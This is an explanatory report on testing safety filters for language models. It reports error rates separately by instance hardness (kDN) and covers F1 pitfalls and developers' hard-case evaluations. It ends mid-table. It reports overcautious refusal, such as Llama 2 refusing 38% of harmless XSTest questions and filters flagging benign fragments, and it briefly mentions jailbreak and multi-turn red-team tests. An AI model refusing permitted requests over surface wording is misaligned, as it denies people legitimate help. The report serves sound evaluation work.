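# Testing harmful-content classifiers by instance hardness: reporting errors near the decision border separately from errors on easy cases

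## What does a safety filter decide, and what does one average score hide?

A safety filter is a classifier that labels a prompt or an AI output as harmful or harmless, so that an operator can block harmful content or send it to a person for review. Companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these filters alongside the main model. The filter is usually a smaller model used only for this task. Researchers also call it a "guardrail" or "guard model".

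Filters differ in what they check and in what happens after they flag something. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that takes a user's prompt, a model's response, or both together. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers can check both a model's input and its output. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters on its Claude Fable models run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so an attached document can trigger a block. The block may come before the model starts to answer or partway through, and most blocked requests then go to a less capable Claude model. OpenAI leaves the next step to developers and advises them to treat the filter's scores as signals, not as automatic blocks.

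### From a score to a verdict

Most filters first produce a number. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, with higher scores for greater confidence, plus a yes-or-no flag. The threshold is the score at which the verdict switches from harmless to harmful. Zaratiana and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 on every test, but an operator can pick another value. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an openly released prompt filter, gives the example of a consumer chatbot and a research environment applying different thresholds to the same scores. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content.

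An operator can make that choice only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. Operators generally want to block very little harmless traffic, but when the filter was allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

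If every text is a point, with similar texts close together, the decision border is the set of points where the filter's verdict changes from one class to the other. A second border is the one the policy would draw if somebody applied it correctly to every text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) distinguish this true border from the model's border in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An error is a text that falls between the two.

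Anthropic deliberately chose where to place the border of its biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules, retrained the filter and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. It still keeps a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely harmless. The company has accepted mistakes inside that band. Blocking a question about ordinary lab results is a different kind of mistake, but both count equally in a single error total.

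### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, of which 200 are harmful under the policy, and a filter gives these (invented) results:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless text | 60 | 740 | 800 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. According to *TRACE* (2026), a test set for filters, a high false positive rate makes a product annoying or useless for people with legitimate requests, and a high false negative rate exposes users to unsafe content.

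Precision and recall start from the harmful class, which *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on filters for AI agents, follows the usual convention in calling "positive". Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 180 out of 240, or 0.75. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 180 out of 200, or 0.90. It is simply one minus the false negative rate. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number:

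F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82

We can calculate the same number directly from the counts, as 2 × 180 ÷ (2 × 180 + 60 + 20). The formula does not include the 740 harmless texts that the filter correctly let through.

Because of this omission, a program that calls everything unsafe can outscore some real models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether stored records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are labelled "unsafe", a program that always gives that answer has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. In general, if a share π of the items is harmful, always answering "harmful" gives an F1 of 2π ÷ (1 + π).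 On the invented test above, that would be only 0.33, so F1 scores are hard to compare between test sets with different shares of harmful items.

The dependence on the mixture is worse in live traffic. If the filter in the table receives 1,000 requests, one of them harmful, its false positive rate of 7.5% produces about 75 false alarms, against at most one correct flag. Precision drops from 0.75 to about 0.01, even though the filter is the same. The false positive and false negative rates are therefore a better basis for comparing results than F1, because each is calculated from one class only. They can still shift if the harmless texts in live traffic are easier or harder than those in the test.

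Researchers still usually summarize a safety filter's performance with an F1 score. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares many filters by one F1 score per test set. One version of the paper's own filter scores 88.87 out of 100 on texts from WildGuardMix, the collection it was trained on, and 69.25 on another collection, ToxicChat. The mean of the two scores, 79.06, would not accurately describe the filter's performance on either collection.

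Averaging across test sets can also hide a change completely. Zaratiana and colleagues tried adding a rule to their filter that counts a response as unsafe if a second component assigns it to any category of harm. F1 rose by 2.1 points on a set of responses to deliberately harmful requests and fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points on three other sets, so the average stayed at 82.7. The average also puts their filter level with WildGuard, a larger filter that scores twenty points higher on one of the four sets.

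Some developers break their results down by topic. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the area under the precision-recall curve for each category of harm. This measure summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and a perfect result is 1. The results run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Their plain mean would be 0.79. Part of that spread may come from how common each kind of content is in the test data, which affects this measure as it does F1. A breakdown by topic still helps a developer who cares about threats but not about sexual content. However, it doesn't separate errors on borderline cases from errors on easy ones within each topic. The sixty false positives in the table could all be borderline chemistry questions, or they could all be easy cases such as requests for a bread recipe.

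### Why some items are easier than others

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use similar vocabulary to harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts made by small edits. One harmless question is about how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running computer program, and its harmful counterpart is about how to "kill a person". A filter that reacts to the word "kill" gets the second right and the first wrong. To get both right, its decision has to depend on what is being killed. The bread recipe is easier to classify because nothing in it resembles a harmful request.

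Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, which refuse requests themselves. Llama 2, a model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions when it ran with its original instructions. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were harmless because of a safe setting, such as a video game. The researchers attributed these refusals to models being overly sensitive to particular words.

Filters make the same kind of mistake. Among the errors Zaratiana and colleagues inspected, their filter had flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime. Newer filters can do much better on such items. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% on the XSTest questions. An item that is hard for one filter may therefore be fairly easy for another,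 so any general measure of hardness has to average across filters somehow.

Harmful items can also be hard to classify. Zaratiana and colleagues found that their filter tended to miss harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. *HaloGuard 1.0* places the hardest cases in real use near the border of the policy, where harmful and legitimate requests use the same words. For example, "accelerant" and "ignition point" apply to both arson and fire investigation. The developers built their training data from matched pairs of such requests.

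### What it means for two texts to be near each other

Describing a text as near a border requires a way to measure distance between texts. The usual way starts with an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds long, by which a language model represents a text. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in space. To get the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two texts, one subtracts their lists number by number, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Two texts are near each other when this distance is small compared with the distances between other texts.

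A small distance between two embeddings usually means that the texts share a topic, wording or style. The texts may still differ in harmfulness, because most embedding models learn from general text rather than a safety policy. One model might reasonably place the question about the Python process among other programming questions, far from any request for help with murder. Another might just as reasonably give more weight to the verb and place the question among threats.

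Gardner and colleagues faced this difficulty when they defined a local border for language. Their definition covers all the texts within a chosen distance of a given text, together with their correct labels, so it needs a distance function. In practice, they had experts write similar texts that differed in a way that mattered, instead of using a formula. Computing a distance takes less work, but it requires a choice that can alter the result. *DRES* (2025), a study of fake news detection, estimated the hardness of the same texts under several numerical representations and found different distributions of hardness, most visibly in a collection of texts about COVID.

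### The proposal

This report examines a proposal to give each test item a hardness value and report errors separately for each hardness stratum, a group of items with similar values. Instead of one F1 score, the filter in the table would have a false positive rate and a false negative rate for its easy items, another pair for its hard items, and perhaps one or two pairs for items in between.

Instance hardness is the estimated probability that a classifier gets a single item wrong, averaged over a varied pool of learning algorithms. Researchers often approximate it with k-Disagreeing Neighbours (kDN), the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in a labelled reference set whose labels differ from its own. kDN therefore measures closeness to the border between labels, which is the nearest it can get to the policy's border. It doesn't measure closeness to the border of the filter under test,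 so an item can score right at the filter's threshold even when all its neighbours share its label.

The idea comes from work on tabular data, where each item is a row of measurements and the distance between items is easier to interpret. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) used it to compare two approaches on 30 datasets. One takes a vote among an item's nearest neighbours. The other keeps a pool of classifiers and selects, for each new item, those that do well on similar items. The paper recommended the simple vote for items with a hardness below about 0.4 and the selection methods for harder items, close to the border. An overall average could not have supported this recommendation. However, part of the result follows from how hardness is measured. A high kDN means that most of an item's neighbours carry a different label from the item, so a vote among them is bound to fail.

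A similar measure of hardness, which doesn't use neighbouring examples, already exists for safety filters. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers content from specialised fields, ran four existing filters on its test items and graded each item by how many filters got it wrong. It counted items as hard if at least three filters failed on them, and 14.37% of the test prompts were hard by this measure.

Whether reporting errors by hardness is worth adopting depends on whether the hardness value can be trusted for language and whether the divided report would change a decision. If the value changes with the embedding, or is high mostly because items are mislabelled, then errors on "hard" items aren't a reliable measure of errors near the decision border. An operator has to choose a filter, set its threshold and decide whether to spend money on better training data or a clearer policy. False positives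 concentrated near the border might point to a problem with the policy or the threshold, while the same number spread over clearly harmless text, such as bread recipes, would suggest that the filter is broken. But estimating hardness takes labelled data and work, and if the operator would do the same thing either way, the two plain error rates are enough.

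## What is instance hardness, and how well does it predict errors?

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier introduced instance hardness in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity* (2014) because accuracy, precision and similar scores describe a whole data set without showing which items classifiers get wrong or why. They worked with tables of measurements, such as medical records and credit applications. Their definition, which averages over a varied pool of classifiers, is still in use. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) uses it and compares the result with a measure from a single algorithm.

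### From one classifier to a pool

Most trained classifiers can give each possible label a probability. For an item with features x and recorded label y, let p(y | x, h) be the probability that the trained classifier h gives to the recorded label. The hardness of the item for that one classifier is what remains:

IH_h(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x, h)

If a spam detector gives an email a 0.9 probability of being spam and the email's recorded label is "spam", its hardness is 0.1. If the recorded label is "not spam", its hardness is 0.9, even if that label is wrong.

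Smith and colleagues derived this expression from Bayes' theorem. A learning algorithm looks for a classifier h with a high probability p(h | t) given the training data t. The theorem breaks p(h | t) into a product that includes one factor p(y | x, h) for each training item. A small factor means that h fits that item poorly.

An item may be hard for h only because of the kind of classifier h is. A classifier that can draw only straight borders, for instance, will fail on items that a more flexible one gets right. To reduce this dependence, the definition averages over all possible classifiers and weights each by its probability given the training data:

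IH(x, y) = 1 − Σ_h p(y | x, h) p(h | t)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible classifiers. Giving them all the same weight would be useless anyway, since every item would then come out equally hard. The weights have to favour classifiers that people have found useful in practice. Smith and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to a small set L of popular learning algorithms and no weight to anything else:

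IH_L(x, y) = 1 − (1 ÷ |L|) × Σ_j p(y | x, g_j(t, α))

Here |L| is the number of algorithms in the set, and g_j(t, α) is the classifier that algorithm j produces from the training data t with the settings α. Instance hardness is one minus the average probability that these classifiers assign to the recorded label.

To choose the pool, they started with 20 common algorithms from Weka, a free machine learning toolkit, at their default settings. For each pair, they measured how often the two algorithms make different predictions. They then grouped the algorithms that rarely differ, cutting off the groups at a difference of 0.18, and took one from each group. This left nine:

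- a decision tree (C4.5) and a random forest, which combines many trees;
- two algorithms that learn lists of rules (RIPPER and Ridor);
- naive Bayes, which multiplies simple probabilities;
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network;
- three algorithms that predict from nearby training items (5-nearest neighbours, NNge and locally weighted learning).

Smith and colleagues accept that another pool would give somewhat different values. They think a fairly representative sample matters more than the pool's exact size and membership.

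### Counting disagreeing neighbours

Training a pool takes a lot of computing, and the result shows that an item is hard without showing why. The same paper therefore proposes several cheaper "hardness measures", each aimed at one possible cause. The simplest of them is kDN:

kDN(x) = (number of the k nearest neighbours of x whose label differs from the label of x) ÷ k

Suppose, for illustration, that two numbers describe each email: how often it contains the word "free" and how many exclamation marks it has. An ordinary email sits at the point (3, 4), and these are its five nearest neighbours:

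| Neighbour's position | Distance from (3, 4) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.00 | ordinary |
| (4, 5) | 1.41 | spam |
| (2, 3) | 1.41 | ordinary |
| (5, 4) | 2.00 | spam |
| (2, 2) | 2.24 | ordinary |

Two of the five labels differ from the email's own, so its kDN is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, which makes it a border item. An ordinary email whose five neighbours are all ordinary would have a kDN of 0. An ordinary email from an overexcited friend might have five spam neighbours, which would give it a kDN of 1.

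With two classes, changing an item's label changes its kDN to one minus the old value. Labeling the email at (3, 4) as spam would raise its kDN from 0.4 to 0.6. Labeling the friend's email as spam would lower its kDN from 1 to 0, making it look like the easiest item in the set.

The other measures reflect different causes of hardness. Tree depth and disjunct size measure how finely a decision tree must divide the data to classify the item. Disjunct class percentage is the share of items in the item's leaf of the tree that have its label. Class likelihood estimates how typical the item's features are of its class, and a related measure compares this estimate with the highest one for any other class. The last two measure how rare the item's class is.

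### How well kDN predicted errors

Ideally, one would measure an item's hardness with classifiers trained on all the other items. This would take too long for a large collection, so Smith and colleagues used 5 by 10-fold cross-validation. They split each data set into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They did this five times with different random splits. The study covered over 190,000 items from 64 data sets and produced 28,750 trained models. A typical item received 45 predictions, five from each algorithm, all from models that had not trained on it.

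17.5% of the items were misclassified by at least half of the nine algorithms, and 2.3% were misclassified by all nine. Only 38.3% were classified correctly by every algorithm.

The researchers then compared each hardness measure with instance hardness by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They calculated instance hardness in two ways, by counting errors and by averaging the scores that the classifiers gave to the recorded label. kDN had the highest correlation of any single measure both times, at 0.830 with the error counts and 0.875 with the scores. Class likelihood came next, at 0.670 and 0.782 (ignoring the sign, since a high likelihood means an easy item). A weighted combination of all the measures reached 0.885 and 0.938, so the other measures add information that kDN lacks.

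These figures pool items from all the data sets, which probably flatters kDN. Items from a difficult data set tend to have both a high kDN and a high hardness, and this raises the correlation even if kDN orders the items within each data set poorly. Somebody testing a safety filter would usually be ordering the items of one test set, so the correlations within single data sets are a better guide. Smith and colleagues list them for 63 data sets, using the hardness values from classifier scores. The median is about 0.75, and the spread is wide:

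| Data set | Average hardness of its items | Correlation of kDN with hardness |
|---|---|---|
| balance-scale | 0.259 | 0.935 |
| spambase | 0.133 | 0.583 |
| vowel | 0.287 | 0.364 |
| titanic | 0.305 | 0.356 |
| mushroom | 0.016 | 0.085 |

The result for mushroom is not very worrying, because the classifiers made almost no errors on it and there was hardly anything to predict. That explanation doesn't work for vowel or titanic, where errors were common. On titanic, disjunct class percentage had an absolute correlation of 0.888, so the errors followed a pattern that a decision tree could find but a count of neighbours could not. Spambase, which records how often certain words occur in emails, is the closest of the five to the text a safety filter handles, and its correlation is well below the median.

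Individual items can also be hard even when their kDN is fairly low. One item in the ar1 data set had a kDN of only 0.37, yet the algorithms got it wrong 91% of the time. None of the other measures clearly explained why either. A report that measured hardness by kDN would count these as errors on a fairly easy case.

### How much of the correlation is built in

Part of the agreement between kDN and errors follows from how kDN is defined. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an item the label that most of its neighbours carry. With two classes and an odd k, it therefore errs exactly when more than half of the neighbours carry the other label. If kDN is calculated from the same neighbours, these errors are exactly the items whose kDN exceeds one half.

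The pool of nine included such a classifier and two others that rely on nearby items. The overlap is even greater when hardness is calculated from classifier scores. The 5-nearest-neighbour algorithm's score is the share of an item's five neighbours that have the item's label, which is one minus kDN for k = 5, so about a ninth of the hardness value is more or less kDN.

However, the correlations for single algorithms suggest that this overlap is not the main reason for the result. If it were, kDN should correlate more strongly with hardness for the three neighbour-based algorithms than for the other six. With error counts, the correlation averages 0.64 for the neighbour-based algorithms and 0.65 for the others, and with scores, both averages are 0.74. The correlation between kDN and the scores of the 5-nearest-neighbour algorithm is only 0.771, whereas identical neighbourhoods would give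 a value close to 1. The neighbourhoods must have differed in some way, perhaps in the value of k or the scaling of the columns.

The built-in part is easier to see in an experiment that varied the neighbourhoods. Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection*, studied two methods that choose one classifier from a pool for each new item, based on how well the classifiers do on the item's neighbours. On 20 data sets, they varied the number of neighbours from 3 to 15, separately for kDN and for the selection methods. Among items with a kDN of at most 0.25, the methods made few errors when the two neighbour counts were similar and clearly more when they were far apart. The link between kDN and errors weakened in the higher kDN bands too.

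When kDN and the methods both used seven neighbours, the items that one method classified correctly had an average kDN of 0.14, and those it misclassified averaged 0.47. Accuracy fell sharply once kDN passed 0.5. Souza and colleagues call the correlation "somewhat expected", because the measure and the methods pick neighbours in the same way. But the correlation was weak on some data sets, such as Monk2, where the misclassified items had an average kDN of only 0.24, so most of a typical misclassified item's neighbours shared its label.

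A safety filter made from a language model doesn't classify by a vote among neighbours in a reference set, so kDN has no such advantage in predicting its errors. Of the nine classifiers, the multilayer perceptron is the most similar to such a filter. kDN had a correlation of 0.668 with the perceptron's error counts and 0.764 with its scores. These correlations are respectable, but they come from tables of measurements. For texts, the result would also depend on whether the embedding places relevantly similar items near each other.

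### Border items, outliers and wrong labels

When kDN is used to locate the border between labels, the relevant values are those near one half, where the neighbours are about evenly split. Ambiguity rises with kDN only up to that point. At a kDN of 1, the neighbours all share one label and the item has another. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which computes kDN for images by comparing their pixels, nevertheless treats a higher value as a sign of greater ambiguity.

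Napierala and Stefanowski (2015), in *Types of minority class examples and their influence on learning classifiers*, keep these cases apart. They studied data in which one class is much rarer than the other, and sorted the items of the rare class by how many of their five nearest neighbours share their label:

| Neighbours with the same label | kDN | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 4 | 0 or 0.2 | safe |
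| 3 or 2 | 0.4 or 0.6 | borderline |
| 1 | 0.8 | rare |
| 0 | 1 | outlier |

An item with only one neighbour of its own class counts as rare only if that neighbour is about as isolated as the item itself. Otherwise the item counts as borderline, because there are probably more items of its class slightly further away.

The method was checked on artificial data where the right answer was known. In three data sets with 60% borderline and 20% rare items, it labelled 58% to 64% as borderline and 18% to 24% as rare. In three others, 10% of the rare-class items were outliers and the classes did not overlap. The method found the outliers almost exactly, but it also labelled 26% to 36% of the items as borderline because they lay close to the edge of their class.

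Those items really were near a border, but the border was clean, and a good classifier could have drawn it with few errors. A middling kDN is therefore decent evidence that an item is near a border and weaker evidence that a classifier will fail on it. In *How Complex is your classification problem?*, a survey of such measures, Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2019) list three sources of difficulty: classes that the available features can't tell apart, too few examples, and a complicated border. Any of them can produce a kDN of 0.4 or 0.6. More data would help with the last two, but not with the first.

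A value near 1 can also mean that the item's label is wrong. In *An Ensemble Generation Method Based on Instance Hardness*, Walmsley, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018) randomly changed between 10% and 40% of the training labels in 19 data sets. They then drew training items at random, giving items with a high kDN a lower chance of selection. On most data sets, this selected fewer of the changed labels than an ordinary random draw would have. A data set on liver disorders was an exception at every noise level.

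The method must become less reliable as wrong labels become more common, because more of the neighbours' labels are wrong too. Suppose the data has two classes and 10% of the labels have been changed at random. An item deep inside its class will have a kDN of around 0.1 if its own label is right and around 0.9 if it is wrong, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. With 40% of the labels changed, the values are around 0.4 and 0.6, and the item would look like a border item in both cases. A carelessly labelled reference set can therefore make items look borderline even when they are clear cases under the policy.

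An item with a kDN near 1 may also be correctly labelled but unusual. Napierala and Stefanowski argue that a lone item of a rare class may represent a valid subgroup whose other members were never collected. They cite medical research in which experts often confirmed that cases flagged by an automatic noise detector were genuine. They therefore advise against deleting or relabelling such items. Walmsley and colleagues gave even items with a kDN of 1 a small chance of selection, to avoid losing real border cases.

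A third possibility is that a hard case is a good imitation of the other class. *A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation* (2020) uses kDN to study software that checks handwritten signatures. Skilful forgeries can have a high kDN because many of their neighbours are genuine signatures, while clumsy ones have a low kDN because their neighbours are other forgeries. Treating the skilful forgeries as noise would be a mistake, because the software most needs to catch them.

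### Accuracy at each level of hardness

*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, which also uses tabular data, provides a fairly complete template for reporting results by hardness. It compares a vote among seven neighbours with 18 methods that select classifiers from the same pool of 100 simple ones. Nearly all of these methods look at the same neighbours as the vote. Averaged over the 30 data sets, the vote was right 77.4% of the time and the best selection method 83.9%.

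The researchers then divided the test items into eight groups by the number of disagreeing neighbours, from none to all seven, and calculated accuracy within each group. The vote was more accurate than the selection methods at kDN values below 0.4. At about 0.7, where five of the seven neighbours disagree, the vote was right around 5% of the time and the best selection methods more than half the time. Above that level, the vote's accuracy was zero.

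The vote's results follow almost entirely from how hardness is defined. With two classes, the vote must be right on every item with up to three disagreeing neighbours and wrong on all the others, so no other method could have beaten it in the easy groups. The 5% probably comes from the ten data sets with more than two classes, where two matching neighbours can occasionally win because the other five are split among several labels. The recommended switching point of about 0.4 is close to three sevenths, the highest hardness at which the vote is always right.

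The selection methods' results are more informative. A method that was right on more than half of the items with a kDN of 0.7 must have used information in the data that counting neighbours misses. The definition of kDN doesn't guarantee such a result, and it wouldn't guarantee a safety filter's accuracy at each kDN level either, so measuring that accuracy would be informative. An ordinary filter should not be compared with one that looks up similar examples in the same reference set.

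*Relating Instance Hardness to Classification Performance in a Dataset* (Paiva, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) presents PyHard, a free tool that places each item of a data set on a two-dimensional map according to its difficulty, so that a user can see where a classifier fails. The map is good for exploring one data set, but a table of accuracy by difficulty level makes it easier to compare filters.

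### When one class is rare

kDN tends to be higher for items of a rare class, because there are fewer items of that class around to serve as neighbours. Smith and colleagues compared items from the largest class of each data set with all the others. The average kDN was 0.172 for the largest classes and 0.348 for the rest.

Items from the smaller classes also really were harder, with an average hardness of 0.41 against 0.16 for other items. Rarity seems to make existing overlap worse. In a chess data set, two items had the same kDN of 0.64 and nearly the same values on most of the other measures, but the algorithms misclassified the one from the largest class 24% of the time and the one from a smaller class 49% of the time. Adjusting kDN for rarity would therefore remove a distortion, but it could also remove some information about errors.

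Souza, Sabourin and colleagues (2022), in *Local overlap reduction procedure for dynamic ensemble selection*, proposed such an adjustment and called it KDNi. It divides kDN by p_o, the share of all items that belong to the opposite class. They first add 0.001, so that a kDN of zero still gives a positive number, and then squeeze the result into the range between 0 and 1:

r = (kDN + 0.001) ÷ p_o

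KDNi = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)

Take a reference set in which 20% of the items are harmful, as in the invented test set of 1,000 texts. For a harmful item p_o is 0.8, and for a harmless item it is 0.2. The adjusted values are:

| kDN | KDNi of a harmful item | KDNi of a harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

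In a region where harmful and harmless texts are mixed at random in these proportions, a harmful item will have a kDN of about 0.8 and a harmless one about 0.2. Both will have a KDNi of 0.50, which means that an item of either class has as many disagreeing neighbours as chance would produce.

The scale works less well at the top. A harmful item with no harmful neighbours scores only 0.56, while a harmless item with no harmless neighbours scores 0.83. If a tester called every item above 0.6 hard, no harmful item could qualify.

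Souza and colleagues (2022) tested the adjustment on 64 data sets with a rare class, as part of a method for choosing classifiers that ignores the hardest neighbours first. On the 28 data sets where fewer than half of the rare-class items were safe, using KDNi instead of plain kDN raised the average F1 score from 0.503 to 0.523 and the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes from 0.609 to 0.667. On the other 36 data sets, F1 dropped from 0.835 to 0.823. The adjustment therefore helped one particular method on difficult data, but this doesn't quite show that KDNi predicts errors better.

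For a report on a safety filter, the adjustment may not matter much, because each of the two error rates covers only one class. Within a class, KDNi ranks items in the same order as kDN, because p_o is the same for all of them. If the tester forms strata separately for each class, for example by taking the hardest fifth of the harmful items and the hardest fifth of the harmless ones, both measures give the same groups. The groups differ when the tester uses one cutoff for both classes.

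### Hardness without the item's label

Calculating kDN requires the item's own label. The advice in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* to choose a method by kDN is therefore hard to follow as it stands, because a new item's label is what the methods are supposed to predict.

A new item's label is unknown, so a usable rule has to rely on its neighbours' labels alone. *Instance Hardness*, from the documentation of DESlib, a software library for selecting classifiers, lists two relevant functions. One calculates kDN from the items and their labels. The other ignores an item's own label and measures how mixed its neighbours' labels are. DESlib uses this second function to decide whether a neighbour vote is good enough for a new item.

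With two classes, a simple measure of this local disagreement is the share of neighbours that carry the less common label among them. This equals kDN or one minus kDN, whichever is smaller. For the invented emails, it gives:

| Email | kDN | Local disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, among ordinary mail | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, near the border | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same email, recorded as spam | 0.6 | 0.4 |
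| Ordinary, among spam | 1 | 0 |

Local disagreement is highest near the border and low everywhere else, so it locates the border more directly than kDN. But it does not detect outliers or wrong labels.

Smith and colleagues found the same pattern with two techniques from active learning, which selects the unlabelled items most worth labelling. One picks the items a classifier is least certain about, and the other picks items that several classifiers disagree on. Both ranked border items as the hardest but failed to mark outliers as hard.

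Requests in live traffic arrive without labels, so an operator can only use a measure of this second kind. A tester with a labelled test set can calculate both. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags two harmless prompts, one with a value of 0.4 on both measures and one with a kDN of 1 and a local disagreement of 0. The first is probably a border case. The second has only neighbours labelled harmful, so the tester should check its label and its position in the embedding before attributing the error to the filter.

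## Do safety evaluations already separate hard cases from easy ones?

Developers already set some hard cases apart. They usually write cases to be hard or collect ones that earlier models handled badly, without counting neighbours. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their hard cases in system cards, which they publish with new models to explain their testing.

These evaluations test the main model's replies to requests, not a stand-alone filter. OpenAI runs them without its system-level safeguards, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic also leaves out the additional safeguards it uses in production. An operator therefore can't learn from the results how often a filter makes mistakes. The evaluations are still useful here because anyone who tests a filter also has to decide which cases count as hard.

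OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training models to give "safe completions", which help with a request as far as the safety policy allows. If a biology question has both medical and military uses, the model can explain the principle and leave out the practical steps. Most filters lack this option, and a filter with two labels has to call the question harmful or harmless. A request close to the policy's border may therefore be hard for the filter and fairly easy for the model.

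Language models also grade the replies in OpenAI's tests. A grader that decides whether a reply is unsafe is a kind of safety filter, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model or the grader made an error near the border.

### OpenAI: cases that earlier models handled badly

For several years, OpenAI tested its models on a standard set of requests for forbidden content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. By August 2025, its recent models were close to perfect on this set. OpenAI wrote that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety and that it would soon stop publishing the results. It introduced Production Benchmarks as a replacement, using conversations that resemble real use and are designed to be harder.

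The new set produced more errors. In the category of threatening hate speech, o4-mini, a smaller model, gave an acceptable reply only 72.4% of the time, and the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did about as badly. The faster model was also significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in that category and in sexual exploitation. Neither decline would probably have been visible on a set where every model scores close to 100%. OpenAI's researchers read the replies about sexual exploitation and found that they broke the policy but were of low severity, which the researchers could not have learned from the error rate alone.

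However, the two sets differ in more than difficulty. Most of the new conversations run over several rounds, unlike those in the standard set. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from length, even in conversations about something clearly forbidden.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is more specific about what "challenging" means. The company built the Production Benchmarks around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It warns that the error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic, and for GPT-5.4 it also estimated the rates in ordinary use. It took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would break it.

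That figure covers a different model and category from the 72.4% above, so the two don't give an exact ratio. But one failure rate is above 25% and the other is below 0.05%, so they clearly measure different things. OpenAI uses a cruder conversion for a test of gender bias. It chose prompts that it considers ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and it divides the result by ten.

Choosing cases by past failure also puts older models at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models, one older than the other, each fail on 100 of 1,000 requests, with only 10 failures in common. If a company builds its hard set from the older model's 100 failures, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on only 10. Real models probably share more failures, which would reduce the effect but usually not eliminate it.

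OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It used other models to generate attacks against its earlier models, and says those earlier models' lower scores are expected for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that supplied no training data for GPT-6 Astra. This is a good check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

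Hard sets also get easier as models improve. OpenAI replaced its previous jailbreak test with a harder one in the GPT-5.4 card. By GPT-6 Astra, it had also dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content, because recent models had saturated them. It advises against comparing scores from different cards, since the policies, graders and data change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on challenging prompts. OpenAI has kept the section's name through several changes in what it measures, so readers can't use the name to track a fixed level of difficulty over time.

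### Anthropic: conversations written to be difficult

Anthropic introduced higher-difficulty assessments in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) reports results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and longer conversations, but has no section called "higher-difficulty assessments".

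The longer conversations are hard by design. Experts on Anthropic's policies write a description of a simulated user, with a personality, goals and tactics. Another Claude model then plays this user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards something harmful. Anthropic gives these results for child safety, as the percentage of requests or conversations that each model handled acceptably:

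| Model | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Single requests, Claude.ai | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
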